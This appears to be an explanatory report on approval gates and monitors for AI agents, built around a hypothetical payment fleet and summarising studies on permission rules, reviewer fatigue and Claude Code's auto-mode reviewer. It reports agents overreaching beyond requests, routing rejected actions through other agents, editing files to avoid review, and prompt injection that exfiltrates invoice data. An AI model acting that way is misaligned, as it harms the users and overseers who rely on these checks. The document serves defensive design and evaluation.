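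In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) argue that different sources of information should influence an agent's permissions in different ways. A user's explicit request might determine where the agent sends a file, but text in a document should not. In the payment fleet, Ortiz could name the supplier to pay, but an invoice could supply only facts for the company to check. In their system, IntentCap, a model proposes short-lived permissions and ordinary code validates them before anything changes.

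### What happened when people wrote their own rules

People who don't know the software find it hard to write rules about tools and arguments. A rule such as "ask before spending money" is much easier to understand and can cover many tools. Yan tested whether such rules protect people better than approving actions one at a time.

The study recruited US residents who didn't work in the software industry, and 113 remained after exclusions. They supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day, in which it sorted email, booked a ride to the airport and organised a trip. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other 7 were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested.

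Each participant used one of three permission designs. The first required participants to decide on every action. In the second, a model had reviewed the actions in advance, allowing eight to run and sending ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. In the third, participants began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

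| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User writes rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach requests approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time on permissions, including set-up | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the design with a model reviewer, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules didn't clearly save time, although set-up happens only once, so the time it takes would matter less over a longer period. Most of the necessary work went ahead in all three groups. In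 the third group, "never" rules blocked 11 of the 385 necessary actions, or about 3%.

The rules had little effect because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. They then approved most of the requests they received. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

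Participants who chose "never" didn't receive requests for those actions, so the people who did may have already been more permissive. That can't explain the whole difference in approval rates, because even if everyone who wasn't asked had refused, the rate would have been 54%, compared with 40.3% in the group asked to approve every action. The study doesn't establish what caused the rest of the difference. Setting rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but this is speculation.

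Access to private information is the clearest missed opportunity. Both actions in this category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without interrupting any necessary work. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, and 23 chose "ask". If all 35 had chosen "never" and made the same decisions about everything else, the group would have blocked about 54% of overreach instead of 40%. But the participants didn't know which actions were coming, so "ask" was an understandable choice.

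There are good reasons to be cautious about the result. Participants spent about 11 minutes on a scripted day, with no real money or messages at stake. The study has a single author. Recruitment was random at first, but Yan later added participants only to the group that wrote rules. Excluding the later recruits gave a similar difference of 25.0 points, but left only 16 people in the rule-writing group.

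The definition of overreach is also debatable, because it includes anything outside the assigned tasks, even if the participant welcomed it. For example, it includes calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 84% to 100% of those asked approved. The categories were broad, and the three designs differed in several ways. The study therefore doesn't show that writing rules makes people less careful, or that more specific rules would fail.

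Unlike these participants, a finance team knows the payment agents' tasks in advance, so it can choose "never" for everything outside those tasks and write narrow rules for the rest. Yan suggests that software could show how often a proposed rule would require a decision, or propose a narrower rule after repeated approvals. For example, messages to a familiar recipient might be sent automatically while messages to new recipients still need approval.

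### When a tool has the wrong label

A system can enforce a rule about deletion only if it can identify the tools that can delete things. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and an MCP server and uses a language model to label each tool's actions from its name, description and list of inputs. Three people independently labelled 120 tools as a standard for comparison. The model's complete set of labels matched theirs for 69% of the 100 tools that Yan hadn't used to refine the model's instructions. Across all 120 tools, the model matched their labels for 73%, compared with 43% for simple keyword matching.

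Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered, and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. In the remaining misses, the model was confident but wrong. The test included difficult tools on purpose, so the error rate may be lower in ordinary use. But Yan didn't test tools with deliberately misleading descriptions, which an attacker could supply.

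These errors didn't affect the experiment with 113 participants, because Yan had categorised those actions by hand, but they would affect a company that relied on automatic labels. When the model labelled each of 10 difficult tools ten times, its action labels also varied for 5 of them.

Even a correct label can be too general, because the program labels each tool once, on discovery, and doesn't look at the arguments of each call. If agent 17's accounting tool can both add a note and change bank details, a single label will either interrupt harmless notes or let dangerous changes through. The company could let a model suggest labels for new tools, but someone in accounts payable should check every tool that can move money or edit supplier records. For those tools, the enforcement point also needs rules on the arguments, so that any call that changes bank details waits for a person's approval,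 whatever the tool's label.

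## Designing human approval for write actions

When a tool call falls into the "ask first" tier, the enforcement point stops it and a person decides whether it goes ahead. This protects the company only if the person can see what the call will do and the software then runs exactly that call.

### From a held action to an executed one

Suppose agent 17 proposes to replace Northgate Paper's account number, as Maria Ortiz asked.

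1. The enforcement point holds the call before anything changes, and saves the agent's progress so that it can continue later.
2. It sends a reviewer the exact change and the evidence for it.
3. The reviewer approves or rejects the request. The system records the reviewer's name, the time, the decision and a copy of what the screen showed.
4. If the reviewer approves, the system issues an approval that covers this one request and works once.
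5. Just before running the call, the enforcement point compares it with the approved request and refuses it if anything differs.
6. If nobody answers by the deadline, the system refuses the request.

An agent must wait for human approval before it carries out a write action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks after an irreversible action is only notifying the person. However, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that agents typically ran a task from start to finish and then let the user inspect the final result.

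The enforcement point, not the model, should decide when an action needs human approval. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) told three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action and had them judge 150 proposed actions five times each. They allowed 78.1% of the dangerous ones. One model treated the words "please execute this" as the approval. Repeated runs of the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time.

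The system also has to stop agents from getting around a rejection. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying and testing business agents, forbids an agent to do this through another tool or agent. If the reviewer rejects the Northgate change, agent 17 shouldn't be able to ask agent 18 to make it. One way to prevent this is to log the refusal against Northgate's record as well as against agent 17. The method also includes two automatic tests for developers to run when they change the software. One checks that the program stops before any side effect and saves its state properly. The other resumes the program with a simulated approval and a simulated rejection, and checks that it behaves correctly in both cases.

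*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets organisations either end an expired approval request or keep it on hold. Ending the request is the safer default for payments, because a reviewer who finds it on hold a week later may approve a change that Northgate has since withdrawn. Treating silence as consent would be much worse, since a fraudster would only have to send the letter when nobody was at work. The company might allow four hours to review a bank-detail change and alert a deputy after two. If the request still expires, the agent can submit it again with up-to-date evidence.

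### Binding the approval to the exact request

An approval that says only "agent 17 may update Northgate's record" would let the agent submit a different account number after the reviewer had checked the first one. To prevent this, the system can take a digital fingerprint of the whole request. If R is the approved request, R′ is the request about to run and H is the fingerprint function, the enforcement point runs R′ only if

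H(R′) = H(R)

and nobody has used the approval before. Changing one digit of the account number changes the fingerprint.

Jing built a system of this kind for agents that run commands on a computer, and testing exposed two mistakes that design review had missed. An early version fingerprinted the description of the intended action but not the file that would run, so an agent could swap the file after approval. A later version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. Making each approval single-use raised that to 100%. The component that runs the action now marks the approval as used, so a fault elsewhere can't leave it valid.

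The finished system let 7.7% of attacks succeed, compared with 98.3% when agents ran commands directly. Approval checks don't account for the whole reduction, because the same system without its sandbox let 30.8% succeed. The finished system also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. Jing designed both the system and the tests, so an independent evaluation might give a less favourable result.

Even an exact match covers only the request itself. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, found that a command a person had approved for a coding agent could have effects not listed in the approval. The project's own settings caused these effects without any attacker, and binding the approval to the command's arguments didn't reliably prevent them. In the payment company, the accounting system might automatically redirect queued payments when someone edits a supplier's account number, so the approval request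 should list those payments too.

### How a permitted step can complete a forbidden sequence

Sometimes an approval request is accurate but leaves out the fact that makes the action harmful. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals.

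1. While working, the agent reads a vendor's note that contains hidden instructions.
2. It follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
3. It asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

Approving the request would send the auditor the data that the user wanted to withhold, even though the user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. To notice this, the reviewer has to connect the pending email with the file's origin and the user's original instruction. A normal approval prompt shows neither, and in a complete log the reviewer may have to find them among a dozen events.

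Hossain and colleagues designed the Cumulative Consent Ledger to make the connection for the reviewer. The screen shows the user's instruction word for word, with the file's history and the exact tool, file and recipient below it. A short statement above the buttons says that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the log entries that support this statement. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the instruction.

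For the Northgate change, a similar screen might look like this:

| Part of the screen | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | "Record the new bank details in Northgate's letter" (m.ortiz) |
| Exact action | Replace the account ending 8603 with one ending 4471 |
| Source of the new number | The letter only; no match elsewhere in the company's records |
| Consequence | Three queued payments, worth €18,400, would go to the new account |
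| Missing evidence | No phone confirmation from Northgate |
| Deadline | Refused automatically at 14:42 |

The information on the ledger comes from a separate monitor that records the agent's actual tool calls and ignores the agent's own account of them. The monitor also tracks where each file came from. If the agent writes file z after reading sources z₁ to zₖ, and L stands for a file's full ancestry, then

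L(z) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ).

The new file is treated as derived from every source the agent read, even those it copied nothing from. This is cautious, but knowing the sources isn't enough in the auditor example, because a proper file of totals also comes from the raw rows. The monitor therefore has to check both what the agent read and how it derived the file.

### Four approval screens compared

Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

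| Screen | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | The description and the tool's exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | Also the original instruction and all events in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Linked consequences (the ledger) | The same facts as the full log, organised around the result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

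The rate of unsafe approvals was 30.8 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the conventional prompt, and 22.5 of those points came from adding facts. The benefit of organising the facts is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the rate was 7.9 points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the ledger may be no safer than a full log. It did seem to save about five seconds per decision, although that interval only just excludes zero.

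A company should at least show reviewers the exact arguments, the original instruction and the relevant history. Linking them is a sensible next step, but it doesn't make reviewers reliable. Volunteers with the ledger still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the violation depended on several intermediate steps, they approved 7 of 30, the same as with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too compressed for such cases.

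The even split between safe and unsafe requests is also unrealistic. If one in 1,000 bank-detail changes were fraudulent, the payment fleet would produce one fraudulent request every ten working days. Reviewers who performed as the volunteers did with the ledger would have about a 76% chance of stopping it, and would refuse about 142 genuine changes over the same ten days. In practice, reviewers who rarely see fraud would probably approve more requests, both genuine and fraudulent.

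Software can do part of the approval work. Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block actions automatically when it found a violation or lacked the evidence to decide. They ran two small open models 120 times each on tasks that contained an attack. Harmful actions went through in 52 and 58 runs without the monitor, and in 6 and 7 runs with it. The number of harmless tasks completed, also out of 120, fell from 104 to 100 for one model and from 110 to 106 for the other. However, the monitor depends on good records, and when some events were missing from the log, the agent completed only 76.7% of harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending such uncertain cases to a person, with a note of what is missing, instead of blocking them.

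### Choosing the reviewer

Surapani and colleagues argue that an "allow this action?" prompt recreates the confused-deputy problem with a person as the deputy, because reviewers can't see how much authority they are granting. They want the owner to give fresh approval for each payment, deletion or permission change. For supplier records, the owner should be someone who knows the suppliers and can phone Northgate to check.

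Ortiz shouldn't approve the change, because she requested it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that a reviewer shouldn't benefit from an approval. That could also rule out the head of accounts payable, who owns agent 17 and may have a target for the number of invoices the agents process. A colleague who maintains supplier records and has no such target would be a better choice.

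The system should enforce this separation. *ContextNest* (2026) describes software that manages the documents agents rely on. Its controlled mode prevents anyone, however senior, from approving a version they wrote. The service that publishes the document runs the check, so altering the approval screen doesn't bypass it. The accounting system could likewise refuse the change if the requester's and reviewer's identities match.

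Another agent is a poor substitute for the second person. Jing cites a warning that agents can in effect approve their own requests by routing them through each other. If agents 17 and 18 run the same model with the same instructions, a forged letter that misleads one will probably mislead the other.

### When to require two approvers

*Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025) calls for approval by several qualified people when an action exceeds a set level of risk. The error rates from the ledger study give a rough idea of what this could achieve. If two reviewers made mistakes independently, both would approve an unsafe request

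0.242 × 0.242 ≈ 6%

of the time. But both would approve a legitimate request only

0.858 × 0.858 ≈ 74%

of the time. The company would stop more fraud, but it would also hold up about a quarter of its genuine changes and spend up to twice as long on reviewing.

The 6% is optimistic because the mistakes wouldn't be independent. Both reviewers would see the same convincing letter, and someone who knows that a colleague has already approved a request may check it less carefully. Hiding each decision until both are in would help, as would giving the reviewers different checks. One could compare the letter with earlier correspondence while the other phones Northgate. Because a second review takes extra staff time, the payment company might require two approvers only when it owes the supplier more than, say, €50,000.

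### Approving a plan instead of each step

Approving a plan once takes less time than approving each step, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a low-level argument. For example, a reviewer who approves "Pay this week's invoices" can't see that one account number is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

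A plan works better if it contains the exact arguments and the enforcement point holds the agent to them. For a weekly payment run, the reviewer could approve one list of 60 suppliers, amounts and account numbers. The reviewer could also see patterns that 60 separate prompts would hide, such as a duplicate invoice or three suppliers that have all moved to the same bank. Any payment that differed from the list would need a new approval. According to NIST, AI providers are working on approved "flight plans" for agents, which could reduce the number of prompts.

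Separate approval is better when the agent can't predict the later steps, or when a single mistake would be serious, which is why bank-detail changes need it.

The agent can also finish its work in a holding area, where a person reviews the result before it takes effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, a file system that works this way. The agent sees its changes as if they were real, but the actual files stay the same until the user accepts the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS (99%) and interrupted the user less. In 8 of 11 other tasks with hidden, destructive side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage. In the remaining 3, the damage stayed in the holding area, and the user had to notice it.

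This approach works only for actions that can wait. A user can discard an agent's edits to a file but can't undo its reading of a password, so YoloFS asks for approval before it allows sensitive reads.

### How long the reviewing takes

At 33 seconds a decision, the median time with the ledger, the payment fleet would need this much reviewing each day:

| Actions that need approval | Number per day | Reviewing time |
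|---|---|---|
| All write actions | 2,000 | 18 hours 20 minutes |
| Bank-detail changes only | 100 | 55 minutes |

Reviewing all write actions would take at least three people who did nothing else. Two people working eight hours without a break could decide about 1,745 requests, leaving about 255 undecided, many of which would expire under the refuse-by-default rule. A conventional prompt would halve the total review time to about nine hours, but the volunteers who used one approved more than half of the unsafe requests.

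Fifty-five minutes is manageable, but it is probably an underestimate. The volunteers had all the evidence on one screen and didn't have to contact anyone. If each bank-detail change needs a five-minute phone call to the supplier, 100 changes take 8 hours and 20 minutes, more than one person's working day. The company could call only about new account numbers and let software confirm simple corrections, such as a misspelt bank name. Price and quantity edits, which also need approval, would add to the total time.

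### What happens to reviewers over time

These calculations assume that reviewers are as careful with the last decision of the day as with the first. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviewing period to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth.

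Approval fatigue would explain this pattern, and two checks support that explanation. The typical change didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the same months. However, the agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the agents' code. If the code improved, approving more of it with fewer comments would be reasonable.

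Fatigue can also lead people to turn approval off. Zhong and colleagues examined 290 public reports of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 cases. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking. The researchers explain this as a reaction to hundreds of prompts per session, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. In 31, including a few of the 80, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to make a proper decision. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine but authorises whatever code the file contains. Weaknesses in the software around the model contributed to 218 cases and errors by the model to 168, so better review alone would leave many causes in place. People tend to report failures, so these figures don't show how often approval works.

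Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models how a tiring reviewer affects safety. A language model or a fixed rule gives each proposed action a risk score, and actions above a threshold go to a person. The person catches every harmful action until they have handled C requests, and then becomes less reliable. After ℓ requests, their reliability is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

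With C = 25, for example, reliability falls to 60% after 45 requests and reaches its minimum of 20% after 65. Turan applied the formula to 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately ambiguous or disguised.

| Requests before fatigue begins (C) | Safest share of actions to send for review | Harmful actions that got through at that share | Harmful actions that got through when everything went to review |
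|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything for review was less safe in each case, because routine requests left reviewers less attention for harmful ones. Judging by the model, someone could also overload a reviewer to get a harmful action approved, and sending fewer routine requests would make this harder.

This result comes from a simulation and follows directly from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed and didn't fit to real people. The three raters who judged which actions were risky were AI personas, and they agreed only moderately. Turan's own labels served as the correct answers. The simulation is a good reason to measure fatigue, but it doesn't justify adopting 64% as a target.

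The share of fraudulent changes caught also depends heavily on C, whose value is unknown. If one person reviewed all 100 bank-detail changes in a row, the formula implies that they would catch about 76% of the fraudulent ones with C = 50, but only about 44% with C = 10. Two people reviewing 50 each would catch all of them with C = 50 and about 67% with C = 10. Turan excludes bank fraud from the model's scope because a bank eventually learns which transactions were fraudulent and can measure its reviewers directly. The payment company can also measure its reviewers directly once suppliers report missing payments.

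### Which remedies have been tested

Reducing the number of requests has the most direct evidence. YoloFS cut interruptions without reducing the number of routine tasks completed, but it didn't show whether people catch more harm when they review everything at the end. The ledger study provides some experimental support for better screens, but it lasted only about 20 minutes per person, so it couldn't measure fatigue over weeks.

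None of these studies tested rotating approvers. Yu and colleagues suggest rotation to stop one person from handling too many agents' changes, and also propose a second look at long runs of approvals. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation, enforced breaks and shorter shifts, based on research into other kinds of automation. They did not test these measures with people who supervise agents. Rotation also has a drawback in accounts payable, because a newcomer may not notice that a letter from Northgate looks wrong.

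Accountants separated roles long before computers existed. Jing's tests show that software can keep proposing an action separate from approving it. The tests didn't involve human reviewers, so they don't show that an independent person catches more mistakes. The payment company should still adopt the separation, since it takes little to implement and stops Ortiz from approving her own request, whether or not anyone is tired.

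Mitchell and colleagues also suggest having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation. For a bank-detail change, the reviewer could read the account number from the letter and type it in before the screen shows the agent's version. This would catch copying errors, but not a forged letter.

The share of planted test requests that a reviewer catches is a more direct measure of attention than the time between a request and its decision, which is a poor guide. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median time rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests spent longer in a queue, while comments became fewer. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that tracking how long reviewers take is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour to suit the measure.

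## How well people and models catch harmful actions

Planting a harmful request among ordinary ones can test a model reviewer as well as a human one. A model reviewer is a separate AI model that allows, blocks or escalates an agent's proposed actions. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and has made auto mode the default.

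### What auto mode reviews

Anthropic's current documentation describes what happens when the agent proposes an action:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It sets aside any "allow" rule broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project's working directory without review. Edits to certain protected locations are an exception.
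3. It sends nearly everything else to the reviewer, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and the creation of sub-agents.
4. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a model that reviews an agent's actions in two stages. The model first answers only yes or no, and is told to block the action if in doubt. If it flags the action, it examines the same material again and reasons step by step. The second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of harmless actions, but raised the share of overreaching actions that were missed from 6.6% to 17%.

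The reviewer receives the user's messages, a file of standing project instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. Claude Code withholds the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. It also withholds the results of tool calls, because a web page or file might contain hidden instructions. The reviewer did worse on Anthropic's overreach test when it received both. It caught the most overreach when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

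Withholding results can hide evidence the reviewer needs. If a reviewer of this design checked agent 17, it would receive the proposed account number and Maria Ortiz's instruction to record Northgate's new bank details, but not Northgate's letter. It couldn't tell whether the agent had copied the number correctly or whether the letter was forged. Claude Code lets developers attach trusted notes to a tool's result for the reviewer to read, so a company could add a warning that the number appears nowhere else in its records.

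To clear a block, a user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch of code that the agent will overwrite. That approval normally covers one action. A user can set a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", but the reviewer looks for it in the transcript each time, so it may be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed "deny" rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

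After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the pending action. If the reviewer fails to give a verdict, the action doesn't run. When an unattended run reached the limit with nobody to ask, the March version of Claude Code ended the run. The current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue, so a company running payment agents overnight would need its own alert for repeated blocks.

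### One planted command in 1,053 sessions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the model reviewer with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

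The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of them blocked a command, and the remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Model allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue probably explains some of the decline, but it can't explain most of the misses, because people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start.

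The testers had little reason to be careful. Their own files weren't at risk, and Anthropic doesn't say how it paid them or whether it penalized them for approving harmful commands. If they earned a fixed fee for finishing, clicking "approve" was the quickest way to earn it. It is also unclear how well they understood shell commands, because the post describes them as professional testers in the text but as developers in a chart caption.

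The post also gives no false-alarm rate (the share of harmless commands refused) for either side. A reviewer that blocked every command would score 100% on this test and be useless. Auto mode clearly doesn't do that in practice, but the comparison measures only how well each side catches harmful commands, not how well it lets harmless ones through.

The choice of commands may also have favoured the model, which works mainly by comparing each action with the user's request. A command swapped in from outside has no connection with that request, while an agent's real mistakes usually look more like part of the task. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If the testers shared a small set, the model's 89% depends on far fewer than 1,053 separate judgements.

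None of these objections is likely to fully explain a gap of 75 percentage points. The result is good evidence that a model reviewer is better than a distracted person at spotting obviously dangerous commands, but much weaker evidence about careful reviewers or subtle harm.

### How people approve actions in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which suggests that they read some requests closely. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

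*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, notes that little is known about whether people who carefully check an agent's code also examine the actions it asks to perform.

Many people avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that turns off both the prompts and safety checks. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Without a model reviewer, these users would realistically have no review at all.

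Anthropic also had a model grade the damage done in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. Serious harm (damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database) that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is overall. Users also weren't assigned to a mode at random, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

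### Why measured miss rates range from 6% to 81%

The March tests used two sets of harmful actions. One contained 52 real cases of overreach by agents working for Anthropic's employees, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The set also included only cases where the employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so it left out overreach that nobody noticed. The other set contained 1,000 artificial attempts to send confidential data elsewhere, and the reviewer missed 5.7% of them.

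In most of the missed cases of overreach that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For example, the reviewer might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of judgement independently with a benchmark called AmPermBench. Its 128 prompts are requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Many are vague, and targets that the user has authorised sit beside similar ones that the agent must leave alone. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when a colleague has a job with nearly the same name. The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode, attempted 253 actions that changed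 something.

| Test | Harmful actions | Missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data theft, March | 1,000 | 5.7% | Not applicable |
| Commands planted among testers' prompts, August | 1,053 | 11% | Not reported |
| Overreach by employees' agents, March | 52 | 17% | 0.4%, from a separate set of 10,000 calls |
| AmPermBench, reviewed actions only | 91 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| AmPermBench, all actions | 142 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

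Part of the 81% comes from actions that the reviewer never received. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting a stored object, it often edited the file that listed them. Auto mode lets such edits run because a developer can inspect and reverse them later. Of the 253 actions, 93 were file edits, and 51 of those were harmful. The reviewer also allowed 64 of the 91 harmful actions it did receive, so the overall miss rate was

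(51 + 64) / (51 + 91) = 81.0%.

Without the unreviewed edits, the rate would have been 64 / 91, or 70.3%, so those edits add about 11 percentage points. The choice of tasks probably accounts for most of the remaining difference from Anthropic's 17%. Ji and colleagues say the rates aren't directly comparable, because they designed their tasks to be at the boundary of what the user had authorised. To recognise that a job belongs to a colleague, the reviewer would need the list of jobs and their owners, which is in a tool result that auto mode doesn't show the reviewer.

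The reviewer blocked more actions when the stakes were higher, but it was not much more accurate. On tasks involving low-impact systems, it missed 88.1% of harmful actions and blocked 9.2% of harmless ones. On tasks involving shared or live systems, it missed 74.7% and blocked 34.8%. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

The benchmark has limits. Ji and colleagues ran each prompt once, and another Claude model judged which actions were harmful. A person who checked 50 of those judgements agreed with 44. The systems were simulated, so editing a list of jobs counted as cancelling them. On a real computing cluster, changing a local list might do nothing. Harm from editing a file is much more realistic for configuration files that another program applies automatically.

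The results describe auto mode in April 2026. According to the current documentation, auto mode blocks changes to a shared cluster by default if they extend beyond the resource the user named, which is meant to prevent this kind of mistake. The exemption for file edits remains, both in the documentation and in version 2.1.288, which *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested. A company that keeps its supplier list in a spreadsheet inside an agent's working directory should add a rule for that file, because an edit to it could redirect payments without review.

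False alarms matter just as much for the payment fleet. If a model reviewer checked the fleet's 2,000 daily write actions and nearly all were harmless, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would mean about 8 mistaken blocks a day, and a rate of 19.8% would mean nearly 400. The company can't tell in advance which rate its reviewer will be closer to, so it should run the reviewer on a few weeks of past payments before letting it block anything.

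### Tests with deliberate attackers

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against the attacks Apollo had shared, Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had never received. The reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught before. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

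Trajectory Labs, another outside company, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of the reviewer's effect, because the models resisted all but 0.09% of attempts even with no permission checks. An automatic review mode in OpenAI's Codex cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, which is clearer evidence that automatic review can help. Anthropic commissioned this comparison too, and notes that OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

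The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests. The download command looks routine, but the program it fetches steals data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this, because the harm is in the code that the command downloads.

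### Using a person and a model together

Suppose agents attempt 1,000 harmful actions like the planted commands. People alone would let 864 through, and the model alone would let 110 through. If both had to approve every action and their mistakes were independent, the number would be

1,000 × 0.864 × 0.110 ≈ 95.

But in Anthropic's study, people were more likely to miss the harmful commands that the model also missed. They blocked 5.2% of those commands, compared with 14.6% of the ones the model caught, probably because some commands looked harmless to both. Both approved 110 of the 1,053 commands, or 104 per 1,000, so adding a person stopped only about 6 more harmful actions in every 1,000.

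| Who has to approve | Harmful actions let through per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Person only | 864 |
| Model only | 110 |
| Both, if their mistakes were independent | 95 |
| Both, from the study's counts | 104 |
| Either one, so that a person can overrule the model's block | 870 |

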